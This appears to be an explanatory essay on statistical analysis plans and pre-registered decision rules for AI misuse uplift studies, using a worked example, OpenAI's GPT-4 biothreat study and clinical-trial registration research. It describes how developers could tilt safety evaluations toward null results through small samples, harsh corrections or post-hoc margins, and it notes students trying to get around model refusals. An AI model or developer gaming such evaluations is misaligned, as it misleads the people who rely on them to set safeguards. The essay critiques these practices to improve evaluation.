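# Pre-registered analysis plans and decision rules for AI misuse uplift studies

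## What an uplift study measures and what a plan fixes in advance

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people with and without access to an AI model perform a task relevant to misuse. The task might be a step towards making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, usually in a harmless stand-in version. If the people with the model do better, the difference is the "uplift". AI developers use these studies to judge whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe them as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial (RCT), the design medical researchers use to test drugs. They observe that these evaluations increasingly inform decisions about AI.

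Medical researchers who run such trials also pre-register them, which means they write down what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see the data, and lodge a dated copy with a third party. A further question for uplift studies is whether researchers should also fix in advance which results would count as danger.

### With the model and without it

Suppose that 12 of 40 novices complete a task with a chatbot's help. We can't tell from that figure alone how much the chatbot helped, since some of the 40 might have succeeded with a search engine and a textbook. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. To measure it, researchers need a second group that has the conventional tools but no model. They assign people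 to the two groups, called "arms", at random so that the arms do not differ systematically in skill or motivation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, suggests training both arms to use AI tools, so that the training itself does not contribute to the difference between them. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If it does as well as the people using it, they may simply be passing its answers along.

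In a benchmark, unlike an uplift study, the evaluator asks the model a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers, and nobody has to use those answers to do anything. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, and for a while they helped companies rule out danger because models did worse than experts on biology questions. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, benchmarks no longer offer that reassurance because models now beat experts on most of them. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

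A high score does not establish that a model would help a novice, though. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer, and laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between novices with and without leading models in how often they completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans in four fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level often enough to meet the study's threshold in all four fields, but by the study's own criteria, access to the model made a material difference to the plans in only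 one.

Not everyone uses the word "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses it for changes in benchmark results and states explicitly that these do not measure human capability. Even figures from studies with human participants may not be comparable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work, and recommends separate figures for users with different levels of expertise. A result such as "twofold uplift" therefore means little without knowing who took part, what they attempted and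 what tools the comparison group had.

### Twelve successes against six

In a hypothetical study, 80 novices attempt a harmless stand-in task. Researchers randomly assign 40 to an arm with only the internet and 40 to an arm with the internet and a model. Six succeed without the model and 12 succeed with it.

The success rates are 15% without the model and 30% with it. The **risk ratio** is 30/15 = 2.0, meaning people with the model succeeded twice as often. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often something bad. The **risk difference** is 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points. The two measures can give quite different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2% also has a risk ratio of 2.0, but its risk difference is only 1 percentage point.

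Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio because it has no units and researchers can compare it across tasks. When nobody in the comparison arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study, this will sometimes happen by luck. If the true success rate without the model is 2%, an arm of 40 people will contain no successes about 45% of the time, and a single success in the other arm then makes the ratio infinite.

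Another 80 novices would have produced somewhat different numbers. A **confidence interval** expresses that uncertainty as a range around the estimate. For a risk ratio the usual calculation works on the logarithm, whose standard error here is

√(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/6 − 1/40) ≈ 0.447,

and the 95% limits are 2.0 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.447) ≈ 2.40. That gives an interval from 0.83 to 4.8. The corresponding interval for the risk difference runs from about −3 to +33 points. The "95%" describes the method: if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The range in this case is very wide. At one end the model gets slightly in people's way, and at the other it makes them nearly five times as likely to succeed.

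The **p-value** is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model makes no difference. A one-sided z-test for two proportions, a common test that counts only gaps in the model's favour, gives a p-value of about 0.054. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one just misses. This does not show that the model has no effect, and 0.054 is not the probability that it has none.

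The choice of significance threshold is disputed. *Principles and Guidelines* sets it at 0.005 for novel causal claims, a tenth of the conventional 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 and warn against harsh corrections for testing many outcomes, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. The disagreement is partly about which error is worse. A stricter threshold makes false positives less likely, but at any given sample size it also makes real effects easier to miss.

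A study's **power** is the probability that it reaches significance if an effect of a given size exists. Suppose the model truly raises the success rate from 15% to 30%. With 40 people in each arm, the same test would be significant only about 48% of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence of safety. For 90% power, the researchers would need about 130 people in each arm. These calculations also depend on the success rate without the model, which the researchers have to guess before any participant attempts the task.

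People misread these quantities often enough that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to the misinterpretations, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reports widespread mistakes even among people with advanced statistical education, including the belief that a statistically significant effect must be large or meaningful.

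### From a number to a verdict

That mistake matters here because AI developers mostly use ordinary words to define the thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards or limits on deployment to levels of dangerous capability. In the versions that Vaccaro and colleagues quote, OpenAI commits to tracking whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic whether it would "significantly help" someone to deploy a weapon. Neither phrase gives a number. "Significantly" is especially easy to misread, since in a framework it presumably means "a good deal", whereas in statistics it means only that a p-value fell below a chosen level. A trial with 5,000 people in each arm could find a statistically significant rise from 15% to 17%, while a trial of 80 people can fail to detect a doubling.

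So someone has to draw a conclusion from the result, and often that is the developer, which has a model waiting for release. METR puts the usual gap between the end of training and planned deployment at days or a few weeks, and remarks that policymakers want yes-or-no answers from research that is full of caveats. On the invented study, one writer could report that the model produced no statistically significant uplift, and another that novices succeeded twice as often with it. Both reports would be accurate, but they would probably leave readers with opposite views about whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

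### Registration, analysis plan and decision rule

Writing a plan beforehand can narrow that freedom, but how much depends on what the plan specifies. People often use "pre-registration" loosely for three separate commitments, which may be in one document or several.

The **registration** describes what the researchers will study: the participants, the arms, the planned sample size, and the primary outcome, which is the one measurement on which the main claim rests. In the invented study, these would be 80 novices, internet access with or without a named model, and completion of the task within a set time. A third party holds the dated copy, so an outsider can later check that the researchers did not change the primary outcome after seeing the results.

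The **statistical analysis plan** specifies which test the researchers will use and how they will handle dropouts and missing data. These choices can change the result. The same 12 and 6 successes produce four different p-values. The one-sided z-test gave 0.054, and a two-sided version, which also counts gaps in the other direction, gives 0.11. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 0.09 one-sided and 0.18 two-sided. Researchers sometimes finish this plan after the study has begun, and it can still be effective if they complete it before unblinding, when the analysts learn which participants were in which arm.

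The **decision rule** classifies every possible result in advance as crossing the threshold, staying below it, or inconclusive. It often uses a margin, which is the smallest uplift the developer will treat as material. The table applies three simple rules to the invented study. The last two use a doubling of the success rate as the margin.

| Rule | Result of the invented study | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
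| Crossed if success is higher with the model and the one-sided p-value is below 0.05; otherwise not crossed | p = 0.054 | Not crossed |
| Crossed if the success rate at least doubles; otherwise not crossed | Risk ratio 2.0 | Crossed |
| Crossed if the whole 95% interval is at or above 2; not crossed if it is all below 2; otherwise undecided | Interval 0.83 to 4.8 | Undecided |

All three rows could have the same registration and analysis plan, word for word. Every calculation is correct, though some of the rules are more sensible than others. A developer that chooses a rule after seeing the figures 12 and 6 is in effect deciding the verdict.

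Gupta and colleagues give a real example of such a rule. Graders scored each plan on several measures, and the authors count the model as giving material uplift if the gain on at least one measure is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and is at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions must hold when participants use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to revise a plan they already have. The authors argue that even a controlled design is difficult to interpret without a threshold specified in advance.

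A study can have a registration and an analysis plan and still lack a decision rule. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began and registered the analysis plan separately before unblinding, but their paper does not include a level of uplift that would have counted as dangerous. This is hardly a fault, since the study offered participants models from three developers and was not testing one model against one framework. But anyone who wants to use the trial to decide whether the uplift is dangerous must now choose their own threshold with the results already known.

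Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should produce verdicts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, concludes that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for such studies. It argues that they should instead aim to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision. This seems reasonable for early exploratory work, but it is much less convincing for a developer whose own framework ties safeguards to a threshold, because that developer will release the model either with those safeguards or without them.

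METR holds that trials cannot be the sole basis for assessing risk, because a trial may understate what people could do with a model once they had learned to use it well. A decision rule can allow for this by stating what the trial result will contribute to a wider judgement, but the more discretion the wording leaves, the less the developer has committed to in advance.

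## How an uplift result can be reinterpreted after the data are in

In the invented study of 80 novices, 12 of 40 succeeded with the model and 6 of 40 without it, and three decision rules led to three different verdicts. Besides the decision rule, a plan can fix which outcome to emphasise, whose results to count and what to compare the model with. Without a plan, researchers can make these choices after seeing the data, and each choice may change the verdict even if it is defensible.

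### Seven choices

The table adds more invented details to the same study. P-values listed without a named test come from the one-sided z-test.

| Choice | One defensible option | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Finished the whole task: 12 against 6, p = 0.054 | Finished the first half: 22 against 13, p = 0.021 |
| Subgroup | All 80 participants: p = 0.054 | The 40 who use chatbots daily: 9 of 20 against 3 of 20, p = 0.019 |
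| Test | One-sided z-test: p = 0.054 | Two-sided Fisher's test: p = 0.18 |
| Correction for multiple tests | None: the first-half result, at 0.021, is significant | Require p below 0.01 because there were five outcomes: it is not |
| Exclusions | Drop two internet-only participants who succeeded by secretly using a chatbot: 12 of 40 against 4 of 38, p = 0.017 | Drop two participants in the model arm who succeeded without opening the model: 10 of 38 against 6 of 40, p = 0.11 |
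| Baseline | The internet alone: 12 against 6, a ratio of 2.0 | Last year's model, in a third arm of 40: 12 against 10, a ratio of 1.2 |
| Margin | A ratio of 1.5: the estimate is above it | A ratio of 3: the estimate is below it |

The subgroup is particularly tempting because there is usually a good argument for it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. One, who works at an AI company, expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that studies conflate what people can do with a model today and what they could do after several years of practice. Someone interested in the future could therefore argue for analyzing only the daily chatbot users, while someone interested in today's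 typical novice could insist on including all 80 participants. Both arguments are reasonable, but it is hard to trust either from a person who has already seen the p-values.

Exclusions cause trouble because participants in the comparison arm can easily use a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines now include AI and that bonuses for good performance may tempt people to break the rules. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest monitoring the comparison arm and removing anyone who cheats, or offering an amnesty afterwards so that people admit it. But the participants who cheat and succeed may be the most resourceful. Removing them weakens the comparison arm and exaggerates the uplift, while keeping them makes the model look less useful than it was.

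The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of a reported uplift. In a table of earlier studies, Vaccaro and colleagues list an Anthropic evaluation in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people without a model, while people with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.5 times as high as people without one. The Opus 4 group therefore scored only about 1.7 times as high as the Sonnet 3.7 group. A developer that compares each new model with its predecessor can report a modest gain each time, even as the total gain over the internet keeps growing.

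The choice of outcome can reverse the direction of an effect. Gupta and colleagues compared plans that people wrote from scratch with plans they revised, and in at least one field the model produced statistically significant changes in opposite directions. Their rule required uplift in both comparisons, and they recommend setting such criteria before collecting data to prevent rationalisation afterwards. Without the rule, Amazon could have chosen whichever comparison it preferred.

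Later analysis can still be useful. Chat logs can show who used the model and how, and several of the researchers interviewed value such analysis for diagnosing problems in a trial. It becomes a problem when readers can't tell whether an analysis was planned from the start or chosen after others had been tried.

### What twenty tests do to a 5% threshold

The more analyses researchers try, the more likely one is to reach significance by luck. If a model has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For 20 independent tests the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So the chance of at least one false positive is

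1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 50 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. Tests on the same participants are rarely independent, since somebody who does well on one outcome will often do well on another. This usually makes the true figure lower, but it is still far above 5%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each would need a p-value below 0.0025 to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Like any stricter threshold, this reduces statistical power. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are closely related.

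Psychologists found this problem in their own work. *False-positive psychology* (2011) used simulations to show that flexible analysis often makes a researcher more likely to find a false effect than to correctly find none. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn say that they and many colleagues had dropped outcomes, conditions or participants to get statistically significant results. They had thought this was wrong in the way jaywalking is wrong, until the simulations changed their minds.

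Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, finds similar habits in studies of how people work with AI. After reading hundreds of papers, he complains of small samples and hardly any pre-registration, and says that fewer than 10% made their data openly available. He did not conduct a systematic survey, but his judgement is still worrying because Vaccaro and colleagues recommend methods from human-computer interaction research as a foundation for uplift studies.

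### Who gains from a null result

A company testing a new drug hopes to find an effect because it needs one to sell the drug. Medical reformers have therefore worried most about false positives, including those that come from switching outcomes after the data are in. An AI developer usually hopes to find no material uplift, because that result strengthens its case for releasing the model without stronger safeguards.

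Bias in an uplift study may look like ordinary caution or thrift, and it can arise without anyone acting dishonestly. A developer can recruit few participants, citing cost. It can apply a severe correction for multiple tests, which many reviewers would praise. It can give participants little training, or a version of the model that refuses many of their questions, so they get less out of it than a determined attacker would. If the estimate is still high, the developer can argue for a higher margin.

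Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, call the general practice "reverse P-hacking", after "p-hacking", which means trying analyses until one is significant. They looked for it in the checks that researchers run in randomised experiments to show that their groups were similar apart from the treatment. About 5% of those checks should be significant by chance. Because a significant check undermines the experiment, a shortage of significant checks would suggest that researchers were avoiding or omitting them.

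In a drug trial, noisy measurements and participants' failure to follow instructions tend to hide the benefit the sponsor wants to find, so the sponsor has a strong reason to prevent these problems. In an uplift study, the same problems tend to hide the danger. They do the developer no immediate harm and may produce a more convenient answer.

Small samples are common. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of harmful tasks, of which four give no sample size and three others had ten or fewer people or teams in each condition. The smallest that counted individuals had eight people per condition. In a study of that size with a pass-or-fail outcome, if nobody in the comparison arm succeeded, at least four of the eight people in the model arm would have to succeed for the p-value from a one-sided Fisher's test to fall below 0.05.

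Developers do not always act on this incentive. Anthropic published a statistically significant result for Opus 4. Amazon found material uplift from its own model in one field, and Gupta and colleagues report that the company then added safeguards and retested the model before wider deployment. Researchers who expect AI to be dangerous may favor a finding of uplift. They can report the subgroup with the largest gap, leave out the correction, or quote a dramatic ratio based on a handful of successes. Academic researchers also have reason to prefer a positive result because it is more interesting.

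A registered plan can prevent a developer from quietly raising the margin or choosing a harsher correction after seeing the results. It is less effective against small samples and poor use of the model, because the developer chooses these beforehand and can register a weak study as easily as a strong one. In those cases, the plan helps mainly by letting outsiders see the weakness before anyone knows whether it benefits the developer.

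### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) shows how these choices can affect the interpretation of a real result. It describes an early randomised experiment with GPT-4, then the company's leading model. The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. They gave everyone internet access and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well, which made four cells of 25 people.

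Participants answered five written research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. In the model arm, the biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and the students used the ordinary version. Some students spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals. Neither version could browse the web or run data analysis. Expert graders who did not know which arm an answer came from scored it for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

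On a scale from 1 to 10, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. Innovation scores were low throughout, and the model had no clear effect on time or perceived difficulty.

OpenAI compared five outcomes on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons. It ran a one-sided t-test, which compares averages, for each one and applied the Bonferroni correction. No difference was significant. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons.

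If the correction covered all 50 comparisons, each p-value had to fall below 0.001. If the model truly improves scores by half a standard deviation, a one-sided t-test with 25 people in each arm would detect the improvement about 54% of the time at the usual 0.05 threshold, but only about 8% of the time at 0.001.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which it treated as a level of increased concern. On almost every task, more people with the model reached that score, but again no difference was significant. In an appendix, OpenAI notes that very few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks. It also reports similar results for a cut-off of 7, so readers can see that choosing 8 over 7 made little difference.

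OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. "At most" is hard to justify because it implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result from a small study does not establish. If, for illustration, the biologists' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval around their gain of 0.88 would run from about zero to 1.7 points. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

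The study also had no agreed margin for "mild". OpenAI said it did not yet know how much additional access to information would be dangerous. Other researchers have since proposed margins that would lead to quite different readings of the result. Gupta and colleagues require a gain of at least 10% of a measure's range, or 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10, so the biologists' gain of 0.88 would fall just short. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and list the GPT-4 study's ratio as 1.15.

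OpenAI presents the tasks, the scoring rubrics and the five outcomes as parts of the study's design. In advance, it also told participants without the model that using any AI tool would disqualify them. It does not mention a pre-registration or say when it chose the statistical tests, the correction or the score of 8.

Readers interpreted the study differently. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called it good news, "sort of". A LessWrong post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* described the mild uplift as no effect, though its author later added a note about criticism of the statistics. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even "at most a mild uplift" might be an overstatement, because the experiment measured access to information and nobody created a threat.

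### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, made the criticism in that note. He argued that the results should leave readers more worried than comforted. He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction, which he wrote makes sense when researchers search through many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis. In his view, this study had one obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate. He would have combined the accuracy scores and run one test, which gives a significant result according to OpenAI's footnote. He described the error as the opposite of p-hacking and guessed that it was inadvertent.

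He also argued that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, especially with 25 people per cell, that the cut-off of 8 was arbitrary, and that cut-offs throw information away. On each of the five tasks, more biologists with the model than without it reached the cut-off, which he compared to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance.

The coin comparison is weaker than it looks because the same biologists did all five tasks. If chance had put a few stronger people in the model arm, they would probably have raised its results on several tasks at once. The objection to the correction is much better, because fifty related comparisons are a poor way to answer one question. OpenAI partly concedes this in its discussion, warning that many statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas false negatives may be far more harmful in evaluations of dangerous models.

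But Marcus also chose his preferred test after the results were public. He may well be right that accuracy was the obvious main outcome, but someone else could have argued for completeness, or for the number of people above the cut-off, for which OpenAI's test on the summed scores was not significant. Dropping all correction would not solve the problem, since 50 uncorrected tests would wrongly flag most harmless models. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its primary outcome, it would have had no reason to correct that test for the other comparisons. Marcus would have had to criticize the design rather than the analysis if OpenAI had registered all 50 comparisons as equally important.

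### Four experts against one

Marcus also singled out one task, on which 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He wrote that, on one interpretation, experts were four times more likely to succeed with the model.

To test the difference, suppose that the model did nothing and the same five people would have succeeded whichever arm they were in. Fisher's exact test asks how often random assignment would put at least four of them in the model arm:

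P(4) + P(5) = (12,650 × 25 + 53,130) / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17.

The denominator is the number of ways to choose five people from 50. In the numerator, the first term is the number of ways to choose four from the model arm and one from the other, and the second is the number of ways to choose all five from the model arm. A split at least this lopsided in the model arm's favor would therefore happen by luck about one time in six. The 95% interval for the ratio, calculated as in the invented study, runs from about 0.5 to 33.

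"Fourfold" and "not significant" are both accurate descriptions of the result, so a developer could quote the p-value while a critic quotes the ratio. A rule written beforehand would have to specify what follows from such a result, including whether it counts as inconclusive.

The figure of 0.17 also makes the critic's case look stronger than it is, because Marcus selected this task from five. If each task had five successes in total, the tasks were independent and the model had no effect, at least one task would show a split of four to one or wider in the model's favour about 62% of the time.

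Marcus said that the fourfold figure deserved serious follow-up, though he did not present it as proof. He called for a larger group of experts and a single pre-registered test without a Bonferroni correction. If the true success rates were 4% and 16%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 105 experts in each arm for 90% power, or 210 in total, compared with 50 in OpenAI's study. Recruiting that many would carry a safety risk. OpenAI deliberately kept its numbers low, partly because every run of the experiment teaches another group of people more about how to create a biological threat.

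## What registration changed in clinical trials

Marcus wanted a single pre-registered test, and the best evidence on what pre-registration achieves comes from medicine. Most clinical researchers have had to register their trials since the mid-2000s, and other researchers have since compared some of the published papers with the registered plans. Registration probably made it harder to claim a benefit that wasn't there. It did much less to stop researchers from quietly changing the outcomes they had registered, because usually nobody compared the paper with the plan.

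### Who requires registration, and of what

A 1997 US law created the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and required registration for trials in serious diseases, but the strongest early pressure to register came from journals. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *Is this clinical trial fully registered?* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) explains that the policy covered trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005. Researchers need publications, so they complied quickly. According to *Clinical trial registration*, ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month after it took effect, and over 40,000 by April 2007.

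ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, the current policy, requires registration by the time the first patient consents. Approval from an ethics committee does not count as registration. The entry must also be public, so the editors do not accept a device trial whose details the registry holds in a "lock box". Researchers who register late risk rejection, and an editor who makes an exception should publish the reason.

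In 2007 Congress extended the legal duty to most controlled trials of drugs and devices, leaving out the earliest phase of drug testing. The detailed rules, in eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), let the sponsor register a trial up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, so a trial can lawfully begin before it is registered. Results are generally due a year after the researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome. Since 2008 the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, has also called for public registration before researchers recruit the first participant. The declaration has no legal force of its own and depends on ethics committees and national laws for enforcement.

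The World Health Organization lists 24 items that a trial's registry entry must contain at minimum, including the planned sample size, the treatment in each arm and the criteria for taking part. For each primary outcome, researchers must give its name and say how and when it is measured. WHO's example is depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after treatment ends. If the paper gives scores at 12 weeks instead, a reader can see that the time of measurement changed.

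The 24 items do not include the planned statistical analysis. In the hypothetical study of 80 novices, registering these items would fix the outcome and the baseline, but the researchers could still choose the test, the subgroup, the correction for multiple tests and the margin after seeing the data. The entry would give the criteria for enrolling participants but not for excluding their results later.

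Those details belong in the protocol, the full description of the trial, and in the statistical analysis plan. A company that wants to test a new drug in the United States must send its protocol to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the trial starts, and the agency's statisticians usually see the analysis plan as well. Outsiders may wait years to see either document, because the eCFR rules require the sponsor to submit them for posting only when it submits the results. The sponsor may also black out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A reader can then compare the analysis plan with the paper, but the main evidence that the plan came first may be the date on its cover page.

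The FDA has rarely used its powers against sponsors who break these rules. Possible penalties include fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal health funding, according to COGR, an association of American research institutions. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only 8 formal ones since 2021. The FDA also turned down a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

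An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results in the registry. The agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and its commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold attribute most lapses to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. The FDA could count the missing results only because the trials were registered. The same kind of list also makes it possible to detect bias in what journals publish. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

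### Fewer positive results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined whether trial results changed after registration began. Kaplan and Irvin collected 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, each funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and costing more than $500,000 a year. They recalculated the effect on each trial's primary outcome and classified it as a significant benefit, a significant harm or neither. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

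If registration caused the drop, the likely reason is that earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most favourable one as their main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a benefit, almost exactly the earlier rate.

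Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. They found little support for some rival explanations. For example, researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so the later treatments did not face stiffer competition from other drugs. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

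According to Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so researchers in many of these trials must have enrolled patients well before they could register. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication. The study therefore can't show what happens when all researchers register before enrolling their first patient.

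The other reason is that significant reductions in deaths from any cause also became rarer, and researchers can't easily redefine that outcome. Five of the 19 earlier trials with usable figures on deaths showed a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. If the choice of outcome explained the whole decline, the results for deaths should have changed little. These numbers are small, and some earlier papers did not report deaths, but they suggest that part of the decline was real.

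Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, but researchers may add other analyses afterwards. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it.

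*Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons in psychology, by Scheel and colleagues, Schäfer and Schwarz, and Toth and colleagues. The studies *Registered reports* and *Study preregistration* cover parapsychology, which investigates claims such as extrasensory perception.

| Comparison | What was counted | With a registered plan | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Positive results, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
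| Schäfer and Schwarz | Positive results | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Positive results | 48% | 66% |
| *Registered reports* | Significant tests, registered reports only | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| *Study preregistration* | Supported hypotheses | 16% | 46.6% |

The differences are all in the same direction, but researchers were not randomly assigned to register. They may choose a registered report to test a doubtful hypothesis or to repeat someone else's surprising experiment. The format also removes two sources of bias at once, the researchers' freedom to pick an analysis and the journal's freedom to reject a dull result.

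Parapsychology is a useful test case because, if extrasensory perception doesn't exist, only about 5% of sound tests should be significant. Registered reports came close to that rate, with 11 of 131 tests significant (8.4%, 95% interval 4.0% to 16.8%). Ordinary papers had more than five times as many significant results as chance would produce. Plain registration seems to have worked less well than registered reports, since its rate of 16% is still well above 5%. That figure also excludes 15 of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry because they had no posted results.

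*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. They rated the registered reports much more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty or creativity, despite a common worry that a fixed plan makes research unimaginative. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any criterion.

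### Outcomes dropped and added without notice

In late 2015 a team at Oxford checked whether five leading medical journals held authors to their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the paper for them, then a second researcher and a senior academic each checked the work.

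The 67 trials had 97 planned primary outcomes, and the papers correctly reported 76% of them as primary. The trials also had 818 planned secondary outcomes, and the papers reported 55% of them. The researchers added 365 outcomes without telling readers they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Only 9 of the 67 papers had no discrepancy that needed correcting.

This was a demanding standard, because the team counted the same measurement at a different time as a different outcome. The team also did not judge whether a change altered a trial's conclusion. Most of the missing outcomes were secondary, but 13 of the 67 papers left out at least one planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies checked whether the discrepancies affected statistical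 significance, and in half the trials they favoured a significant result.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 papers with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average wait of 150 days.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* defended the changes, arguing that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". A plan may need changing, and the reporting guidelines that the COMPare team applied allow this as long as authors disclose and explain the changes. Authors had disclosed only about 14% of the outcomes they added. The COMPare team also added two outcomes to its own study after writing the protocol, and it told readers so.

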